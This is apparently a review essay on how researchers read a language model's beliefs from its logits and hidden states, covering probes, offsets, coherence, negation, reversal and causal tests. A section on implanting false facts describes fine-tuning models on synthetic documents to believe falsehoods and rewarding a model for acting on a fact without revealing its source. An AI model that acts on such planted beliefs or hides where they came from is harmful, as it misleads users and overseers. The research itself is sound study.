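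They then scored the answers in four ways. The first two were the probability of the answer and the same probability normalised for length. The third, called P(True), was the probability that the model would label a proposed answer correct. The fourth was a linear probe that read the hidden state after the question and answer. Gemma's scores for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" show how the measure works:

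| Answer | Right? | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma's most probable answer was "BMW". The probe ranked the two correct answers above the other four, but its scores make sense only as a ranking, because a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six.

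The probe had a higher average $K$ than every probability score for all three models and all four kinds of question. It beat the best probability score by an average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best of the probability scores, so the models were better at recognising right answers than at producing them.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added right answer above every wrong one. Under stricter conditions, including that the model give the right answer a probability below 0.01, this happened for 7.2%. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised this only to 23.7%. Adding the missing right answers to the choices raised it to 32.0%, but a real user would have no way to add them.

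### A model that always answered YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a much simpler reason a model can seem ignorant, which is that it gives every question the same answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 items had a valid conclusion. In the other half, the researchers had made each conclusion invalid with a single change, such as reversing its meaning or swapping two things it mentions. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so it was right half the time.

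A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The researchers trained the probe on 29 of the test's 30 logical structures and evaluated it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. But the margin of "YES" over "NO", which needs no training, already had an AUC of 0.887, so the model did tend to give valid conclusions higher margins. However, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and the model answered "YES" even when the margin was lowest.

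Subtracting about 2.9 from every margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose this number using 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. Subtracting the median margin instead worked just as well. This required no labelled items, but the researchers had to know that half the conclusions were valid. Subtracting an offset estimated from a content-free input raised accuracy to only 56%.

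Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 82%, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The ranking of individual items changed somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between their margins before and after, but the examples seem to have helped mainly by recentring the margins and only slightly by improving the model's judgement of the logic.

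Post-training didn't create the offset. The base version of the same model already had one of 2.6 standard deviations, whereas the base version of the 4-billion-parameter model was close to zero. Larger models also did much better on the task:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin's sign | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
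| Accuracy after subtracting the fitted number | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's margins were fine, but its written replies were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 to about 0.01 in the larger models. Of the 82 items that the 4B model got wrong, the probe got 52 (63%) right. Its overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must also have missed about 30 items that the model got right.

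### Changing the prompt and the labels

Villuri and colleagues tested how often an offset causes low accuracy, using 120 combinations of five models from three families, three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations whose labels were meaningful words such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, the models did no better than guessing. The ranking of the items changed much less. For the 4B model, correcting the offset reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2.

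The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, for example "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones. Reversing the sign of the margin would give an AUC of 0.97, so the margin did contain information about validity, but the model had connected it to the wrong letters. An offset correction can't fix this, because subtracting the same number from every margin doesn't change their order.

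### Was the information about logic?

A probe can also recognise a spoiled conclusion because it sounds odd, without checking it against the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 on the full text. Without premises, the AUC was 0.933 for conclusions that the researchers had simply negated, but only 0.592 for conclusions that used the same words with the roles swapped. Including the premises raised the AUC for the role-swapped conclusions to 0.915. So the hidden states do contain information about whether the conclusion follows, but the headline figure of 0.964 overstates how much.

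A second task removed this clue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes several moves, and the model has to judge a statement about where it ends up. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not indicate whether the statement was true, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no information to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the probe recovered partial information that was mostly absent from the margin.

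Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write their own conclusions, which is closer to how most earlier studies tested probes. They compared a hidden-state probe with a classifier that used only ten visible features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. For the 4B model, with careful labels from two stronger models, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The wrong answers were often fragments, so anyone could spot them without looking inside the model. Labels based on keyword matching also depended partly on the answer's surface features, so probes could score better by detecting those features.

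### Can an offset explain the hidden facts?

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. That fits their own test, but it doesn't follow for Gekhman and colleagues' result, because $K$ compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change their order. In the Volvo example, a general tendency to call answers correct would raise P(True) for both "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses". This offset could affect $K$ only by pushing both scores so close to 1 that rounding makes them equal.

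AUC also ignores offsets, so the fair comparison in Villuri and colleagues' test is between the probe's AUC and the margin's. The probe's AUC was higher by 9% at 0.6B parameters and by about 1% at 8B, far less than the average lead of 40% that Gekhman and colleagues found in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks may explain much of this difference, because the prompt contains everything needed to check a logical conclusion, whereas the name of an obscure musician's record label has to come from the model's parameters.

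The gap Gekhman and colleagues found could also come from the wording of the answers. In the Volvo example, both right answers repeat a word from the question and none of the wrong ones do. Ranking answers that share a word with the question above those that don't would get all eight pairs right without any information about buses. The researchers removed questions that contained the whole reference answer, but not those that contained only part of it. The same rule could help with questions about married couples who share a surname, though it seems much less useful for questions about who wrote a book or which label released a record.

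The probe may have learned other shortcuts from its training data. Each right answer in the training set exactly matched the reference text, while each wrong one was sampled from the same model at a temperature of 2, which produces more unusual text. A probe could therefore learn to give higher scores to names written in the style of the reference answers. When the researchers later added a reference answer that the model had never produced, its style might have raised its score. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because "BMW Group" looks as much like a reference answer as "Volvo Buses" does, but it could inflate the 9%.

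The probability scores may also have been weaker than necessary. For P(True), the model chose between "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, always in that order. Villuri and colleagues' test with reversed letters shows that a poor link between letters and meanings can damage the ranking itself, which $K$ does measure. The words "yes" and "no" might have worked better. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the probability scores used none.

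The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible score based on output probabilities, but the experiment included only three. A classifier trained on the full list of logits would also count as such a score, and that list preserves nearly all of the final hidden state. Taken literally, the definition means that little knowledge at the last layer could qualify as hidden. The result is better evidence that the usual ways of scoring answers miss information than that the information never reaches the output.

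### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment would compare the probe with two stronger alternatives on the same questions and candidate answers. One would be a classifier that uses only the text of the question and answer, including shared words, length and style. The other would be a classifier trained on the output logits for the same labelled questions as the probe. The experiment would test all three on a kind of question missing from the training set. If the text classifier matched the probe, the probe's advantage over the standard scores would be little evidence about the model. If the logit classifier matched it, the information would have reached the output, and the standard scores would have failed to extract it. If the probe still did clearly better than both, that would be good evidence of hidden knowledge.

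The researchers could also check the 9% easily. Along with the missing right answer, they could add a wrong name of the same type, from the same database, that the model had also never produced. If the probe often ranked that name first too, it would be responding to style.

Another control is a probe that reads a different model's hidden states. Even if this probe does just as well, the first model may still have hidden knowledge, because the second model may know the same fact. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, addressed this by examining questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. On the full test sets, the model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage, which isn't surprising, because the models were both right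 or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions.

Where the models differed, a probe on the model's own hidden states outperformed the other probe in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. It closed about 5% of the distance between the other probe's AUC and a perfect score. In a version of the test that added a larger model, the AUC gains on TriviaQA were only 0.015 to 0.034. The probe had no advantage in mathematics. This is evidence that hidden states contain some information specific to what each model has memorized, but the probes read only the question, before any answer. They could predict whether the model would succeed without any information about whether the bus came from Volvo or BMW, so the study doesn't settle the dispute about $K$.

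Two other results suggest that comparing answers to the same question is the right approach. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt, a difference within the noise. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states early in a model's reasoning also added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Much of probes' apparent ability to predict correctness could therefore come from detecting question difficulty, which $K$ excludes by design.

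### Knowledge that needs the right context

Changing the prompt, like using a probe, can uncover information that a question fails to bring out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. In one prompt, the model had to continue the passage, and in the other, it had to answer a question added at the end. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the gradable replies to either prompt were right, and as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

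By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. For reversed questions, the models often recognised the right answer in a list even when they couldn't produce it. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some knowledge that seems accessible only through hidden states may just need a better context.

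This is plausible for Gekhman and colleagues' questions, which each had a single short wording. It also lets outside researchers study leading commercial models, whose hidden states they can't read. The passage could sometimes make an answer easy to guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. A model that can finish a Wikipedia passage may have memorised the passage without being able to use the fact elsewhere, so saying that a fact is "stored" here is a much weaker claim than saying that it is "believed".

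### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, the margin and a probe together can help to find out why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | Subtracting the offset |
| Output direction misses the information | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
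| Information absent | Low | Low | Nothing tried on the same text |

A wrong threshold is the easiest problem to detect because the check requires only the margins for a balanced set of items. Researchers should do this check before training a probe. An AUC far below 0.5, as with the arbitrary letters, suggests reversed labels instead.

The output direction misses information when the probe does well and the margin doesn't. The short ant paths are a mild example. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) describe a similar split in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The two probes gave different answers, and the first was right more often than the model. To show that the output direction misses information, a probe has to be more accurate than both the margins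 and a classifier that sees only the text. Being more accurate than the model's choices isn't enough, because a preference for certain letters can make the choices wrong while the margins remain useful. Other wordings are also worth trying, since a better prompt might bring the same information into the output.

Two low scores, as on the long ant paths, suggest but don't prove that the model hasn't worked out the answer. A linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum can extract, and it may have been trained on too few examples or read the wrong layer. The model may also have the relevant fact in its parameters without retrieving it for this text. The hidden states then won't contain the fact until a different stem or question prompts the model to retrieve it.

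## Testing whether the readout behaves like a belief

To count as a belief, information about whales in a model's logits or hidden states should fit with the model's other beliefs and affect what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling something in a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each comes in degrees, so a representation can be more or less like a belief. They wrote the standards for representations inside the model because they doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from behaviour alone. A logit readout is behaviour, but researchers can adapt all four standards to it.

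### The four standards as tests

Accuracy requires the readout to favour true answers on subjects where the model ought to be right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. An interpreter starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, before moving to harder ones, such as monetary policy. The test set can therefore include questions about whales and capital cities but not about free will, even though people would most like to know what models believe about contested questions.

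Coherence requires the probabilities of related claims to be consistent. If a model gives "Whales are mammals" 0.9, it should give "Whales are not mammals" 0.1, and the same method should give "Whales are mammals and salmon are fish" a probability no higher than 0.9. Rewording a claim should not change its probability. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

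Uniformity requires one method of measurement to work across topics. A researcher could test this by fixing the wording, scoring rule and offset using statements about animals, then applying them unchanged to statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence against uniformity inside models. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating the hidden states of true statements from those of false ones seemed to differ even between positive and negated statements about cities.

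The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. The probability of "mammal" trivially affects the next token, so a test of the readout has to check effects on other text. If a change to the model lowers the probability of "mammal" after the whale stem, the model should also stop allowing for trips to the surface when it plans how to track a whale.

Accuracy and coherence together are not enough to show that the readout reflects what the model believes. As with the truth probes, a readout that tracked a property such as "believed by most Westerners" would pass both tests.

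### Philosophers who would ask for less or more

In decision theory, Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey derived a person's beliefs from preferences alone. Donald Davidson thought an interpreter could work out people's beliefs from what they say and do, by assuming that most of those beliefs are true and consistent. Neither approach requires a representation inside the head. If a model's completions, answers and plans all fit with whales being mammals, that could be enough for the model to believe that whales are mammals, and uniformity would not matter.

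Herrmann and Levinstein reply that models provide too little behaviour to infer beliefs from. To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, you can let them choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model can't receive the dollar, and it may have no preference for money. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2024, because researchers can now give models long tasks with tools and observe which facts the models rely on. But it's still unclear what would count as a model's preferences.

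Other philosophers would ask for more. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe their view, Bender and Koller doubt that a model's words refer to anything or that the model intends to communicate, and no pattern of probabilities could settle either question. Another possible requirement is stability over time, since a person's beliefs mostly persist from day to day and change sensibly with new evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave this out because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires it. Five of the six models in the coin-toss experiment of Li, Wu and colleagues would have done badly by that standard, because they responded differently to the same new tosses after equivalent records of past ones.

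### Negated stems and questions

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted negations into LAMA's stems and gave both versions to BERT and other models of the time. The models barely distinguished between the two versions, and could predict "fly" after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot".

An open-ended negated stem is an awkward test of coherence. "A whale is not a" has thousands of true endings, and writers usually choose one that a reader might have believed, such as "fish". The probabilities of "mammal" after "A whale is a" and "A whale is not a" don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate probability distributions. To be coherent, the model only has to stop favouring "mammal" after the negated stem.

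Recent models still fail a similar test. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, added "not" or another negation to questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and counted how often eight models repeated an answer that was correct for the original question. The rate ranged from 37% for Gemma 3 27B to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. The results also varied by subject, with Claude Sonnet 5 changing its answer for 74% of questions in one set about images but only 35% in a set of reasoning problems.

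These errors don't show that Claude Sonnet 5 doubts that Madrid is the capital of Spain. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. But the models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, and someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital should find it easy to rule out Madrid as an answer to this question. Treating the "not" as a mistake could also produce this pattern, if the models are most confident about facts that people often ask for.

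Yoon and colleagues also looked for the cause inside four open models. Negation shifted the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in much the same direction for every question. Subtracting that direction in Gemma 3 12B restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. After this shift, later parts of the model weakened the retrieval of "Madrid" and promoted a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". This suppression could fail when the support for "Madrid" was strong.

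Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a somewhat different account in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They found that open models have components that handle negation correctly, but that attention in the late layers promotes simple shortcuts. Removing those attention modules greatly improved accuracy. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B processed negation less by suppressing the negated idea than by building a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" pointed towards liquids and solids. On either account, a model can have the fact and still mishandle the "not". The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation appears as a prefix instead of the word "not".

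### Do the probabilities add up?

A cleaner test asks one yes-or-no question about a claim and another about its negation. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, did this with 160 items that each had three possible labels. For a pair of sentences, for example, the labels were entailment, neutral and contradiction. For each label they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which made 480 pairs. They compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it to return probabilities for such questions:

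| Source of the probability of "yes" | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Same answer to both questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 41.7% |
| Qwen, written percentage | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Jev | 0.064 | 6.7% |

Qwen's first-token answer was "no" to both questions in 196 of the 480 pairs. The readout was also no more coherent where the model was more confident.

An offset towards "no" would have this effect. Suppose the margin of "yes" over "no" is +2 for "Whales are mammals" and −2 for "Whales are not mammals". The probabilities of "yes" are 0.88 and 0.12, which add up to 1. An offset of −3 changes the margins to −1 and −5, and the probabilities to 0.27 and 0.01. The model now rejects both statements, although it still ranks the true one far above the false one. In general, the offset for a claim $A$ and its negation is the average of their margins:

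$$b = \frac{m(A) + m(\neg A)}{2}$$

Researchers can use this to estimate an offset without labelled items. Subtracting each pair's own offset would make every pair coherent by definition, so for a fair test, researchers would estimate a single offset from some pairs and apply it to the others.

Li and colleagues found that Qwen gave too little probability to the alternatives to a label even when they asked whether the label was "either Y or Z", so trouble with the word "not" doesn't explain Qwen's result.

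The choice of formula can hide such failures. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) defines a violation as

$$v = \max(0,\ p(A) + p(\neg A) - 1)$$

A model that gives both statements a probability of 0.1 is perfectly coherent by this formula. The paper therefore also tracks the sum of the two probabilities to measure how far the model commits to an answer. Measuring how far the sum is from 1, as Li and colleagues did, would catch this case, but a model that gives 0.5 to everything passes both tests.

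Other tests use more of the probability axioms. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines the law of total probability, which connects the probability of an event to its probabilities under each of several conditions. If a train is late 50% of the time in rain and 10% of the time otherwise, and the chance of rain is 25%, then its overall chance of being late must be 20%. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models, and persistent incoherence on an item was a sign that the model was wrong about it. A coherence test can therefore flag errors on questions nobody has answered yet.

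Neither a model nor a person can be expected to be perfectly coherent. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), no model's probe-based probabilities met all four constraints in more than 0.206% of cases on any subject. But the test allowed an error of only 0.00000001, so we can't tell from this figure whether the violations were large.

### Facts asked backwards

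If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether models make this step. They invented facts about celebrities, fine-tuned GPT-3 on each fact in one order with 30 paraphrases, and asked about it in both orders. The largest model's accuracy was:

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
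|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model might score zero here while still assigning a higher probability to the right name than to other names. To check, Berglund and colleagues gave models the description and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no detectable difference at any model size, so the readout showed no more evidence of the fact than the written answers did.

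The models could easily reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so they had learned how the relation works. The problem was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Training to protect people's privacy might have made GPT-4 less likely to answer, but base Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

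Later work suggests that the order of the training text is the main cause. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates order from meaning in a controlled experiment and concludes that models understand inverse relations. When the training data included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got large improvements by also training on text with word order reversed but names kept intact.

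In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that after ordinary next-token training, Gemma 3 4B still had near 0% accuracy on reversed facts, even though most of the other facts in its training data appeared in both orders. Training it to restore hidden words raised accuracy on the invented celebrities to 45%, and BERT reached 86%. But accuracy fell back to zero if the training never required the model to predict the name that answers the reversed question.

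Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the hidden states for a fact and its reverse. The states were far apart, and the researchers couldn't find a consistent step from one to the other using a linear probe. They conclude that the models had probably stored two separate entries. Some distance is unavoidable, because the two states have to produce different words. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a correct reversed answer as proof of a single underlying belief, since training may just have added a second association.

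The reversal curse is also much weaker in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in any order. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves for a one-layer version that learning to recover A from B stores a link between the words that doesn't depend on their positions. The model can then reuse the link when the order changes. For ordinary language models, a low probability after a reversed stem is poor evidence that the model rejects the fact, so researchers should report readouts in both orders.

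### Grammar, plausibility and frequency

Even a readout that passes these tests has several causes, because a sentence's probability depends on its grammar, how plausible its message is, and how common its words are. Grammar is a useful test case because linguists largely agree on which sentences are correct.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) begins with two sentences. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake. The other, about a key too rusty to go into its keyhole, is grammatical, but it is much longer and its message is unusual. The ungrammatical sentence is almost certainly more likely, so a high probability doesn't show that a sentence is grammatical.

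Researchers usually avoid this by using minimal pairs like Hu and Levy's. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the feature being tested, so most of the other influences cancel.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with a probe for grammar. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, and spoiled copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the spoiled copies using the hidden states of six base models. The probe did better than sentence probabilities on three English tests of grammar. Its training text was all English, but it also worked in other languages. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B on a Dutch test:

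| Score | Right sentence chosen in minimal pairs | AUC across all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 86% | 0.63 |
| Probe | 84% | 0.73 |

Sentence probability was slightly better than the probe at choosing between paired sentences. It was much worse at ranking all the sentences together, even after length normalisation, because differences in message and vocabulary no longer cancelled out. The probe's scores were only weakly correlated with the probabilities, so the hidden states seem to contain information about grammar that a sentence's probability obscures.

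The results reversed when both sentences in a pair were grammatical but one described a less plausible event. On these pairs, probability did better than the probe. This is encouraging for measuring beliefs, although a plausible claim can still be false. For example, "The composer was born in Rome" and "The composer was born in Florence" are equally plausible and grammatical, but at most one can be true.

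A minimal pair can isolate grammar but not truth, because a false version of a claim always means something different from the true one. Repeating the whale comparison with salmon removes the effect of word frequency, but the remaining difference could reflect a belief about whales or just a strong association between "whale" and "mammal".

### Changing what the model represents

A readout also doesn't show how the model computed it. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared the probabilities that GPT-2 and a small Pythia model gave to sentence endings. At the last layer, the two models' probabilities correlated at 0.92. But in GPT-2 the probabilities changed sharply just before the output, while in Pythia they rose gradually from layer to layer. To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see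 whether the model's output changes.

In a 2023 study, Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separated a model's hidden states for true statements from those for false ones. They moved a statement's hidden state along this direction and checked whether the model switched between the answers "True" and "False". If it does, the direction affects the answer, but it might affect only how the model labels statements. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest a more demanding test. Suppose a user is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that information to give advice.

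Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether changing a model's representation of one statement affects its representation of another that follows from it. One of their prompts describes a picture as "Four children are playing in some water" and then gives the statement "The children are wet". They moved the representation of the first statement along a truth direction and measured the position of the second along the same direction. The results from Llama 2 and OLMo models suggest that such directions are one cause of the inference.

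The same probes also responded to irrelevant text, which a belief shouldn't do. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the first statement with an unrelated one, or with random characters, the score for the second statement often changed. Random characters are not evidence that children are wet, as a picture of them in water would be. A representation can play a causal role in reasoning and still respond to things unrelated to the truth.

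### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can teach a model a false fact instead of editing a hidden state, then see how far the change spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts, including that people should bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They tried three methods on Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to the model's parameters, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with ordinary web text.

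They tested the model on tasks only distantly related to the fact: writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot its ovens run. Prompting and synthetic documents both affected these tasks, but direct edits mostly didn't, even though they could change what the model said about cakes.

Prompting did much worse than training on documents when the model was challenged. When Slocum and colleagues told the model to answer according to what it actually believed, or had another model argue against the false fact, the prompted model often stopped asserting it. The model trained on documents mostly kept asserting it, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false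 when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so whether the model believes the law depends on the task.

Probes gave similar results. A standard truth probe classified most of the implanted facts as true, including the prompted ones. Slocum and colleagues then used a smaller Llama model to train probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented events after the end of the model's training data. The probes may have detected differences in wording rather than disbelief, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

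Training on documents requires a new model for every set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to accept whatever fact appears inside a special tag in its prompt. One test fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that accepts it should give a high altitude for Canada's capital, and should object when a user asks for ferry routes with a view of the New York skyline.

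On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% in the original Qwen3-8B to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" in the middle layers. The count was high when the original model read a false fact in the tag, while in the trained model it was about the same for false facts as for true ones. But the trained model gave in more easily when contradicted than models trained on documents about a single fact.

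They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. This improved the scores but made them harder to trust, because the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. The same problem affects any readout that developers use as a training target.

Sutradhar and Roger gave models the prompt "Is X real or fictional? It is" for 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". They subtracted the average probability of "real" for the fictional things from the average for the real ones, so a perfect score is 1. The model trained with the tag kept most of the original model's ability to tell the two apart, but models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of it. So training can change readouts unrelated to the implanted fact.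 If a model gives a higher probability to "fish" after training on documents about whales being fish, researchers also need to check whether the probabilities of unrelated false claims rose. If they did, the model may have become more likely to accept any claim.

### Rival explanations for a high probability

Suppose "mammal" has a high probability after the whale stem, and the controls for offset, grammar and word frequency haven't changed this. The model might believe that whales are mammals, but it could also have memorised a phrase, associated two words or adopted the view of an imagined speaker. Each alternative makes a different prediction:

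| Explanation | Test | Prediction if it is right | Prediction if the model believes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised phrase | Ask about a distant consequence | The answer doesn't reflect the claim | The answer follows from the claim |
| Word association | Put "Fish?" before the stem | "Fish" becomes much more likely | Little changes |
| Imagined speaker | Change the speaker, then set a practical task | The readout and the task both follow the speaker | Only the readout follows the speaker |

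A test for a memorised phrase has to use a consequence that the training text is unlikely to state. "Whales breathe air" is probably as familiar as "Whales are mammals". It is better to ask whether a whale would survive a day in a net held under water, because the model has to connect the net with breathing. Slocum and colleagues' estimates of bakery costs work the same way. A wrong answer is weaker evidence than a right one, since the model might believe the claim and fail at a later step.

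Kassner and Schütze tested for word association by putting a misleading word before stems that the larger BERT had completed correctly. Adding "Talk?" before "Birds can" easily distracted the models, although a one-word question is no evidence about what birds can do. The test should also put the misleading word before other subjects, to measure how much repetition alone raises that word's probability. A further check is to negate the stem. If "mammal" is still the most probable next word after "A whale is not a", association is a likely cause, though the model may also have mishandled the "not".

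The readout may also reflect the beliefs of an imagined speaker, which is harder to rule out. If the stem names Ishmael as the speaker, the model could give "fish" a high probability and still believe that whales are mammals. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues that used stories in which a character's belief could be wrong. Linear probes could decode both what the character believed and what was true in the story, so a model can represent the two separately. To test which representation guides the model's behaviour, a researcher could have Ishmael describe the whale and then ask the model how to keep the animal alive.

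Changing the speaker can also make a model look incoherent when it isn't. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for a whole set of questions and testing whether its probabilities fit together within that role. If the model calls a whale a fish as Ishmael and a mammal as a biologist, each answer is consistent with its speaker. A claim that guides the model's answers in every role, including practical tasks with no named speaker, is a much better candidate for the model's own belief.

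Even then, the model could be tracking what most people believe rather than what is true. The only way to tell is to test it on common misconceptions, where popular opinion contradicts the evidence. These questions have to come from subjects where researchers already know the answer, so a model that answers them correctly could still follow popular opinion on other subjects.

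## Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a researcher has to decide when to read the next-token probabilities. Suppose a model is asked, "A whale surfaces at 9:00 and then every 35 minutes. When does it surface for the sixth time?" The right answer is 11:55, five intervals after 9:00. Probabilities read straight after the question reflect only what the model can work out without writing anything. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can complete before it starts the answer. Once it has written "five intervals make 175 minutes", later tokens can build on that result.

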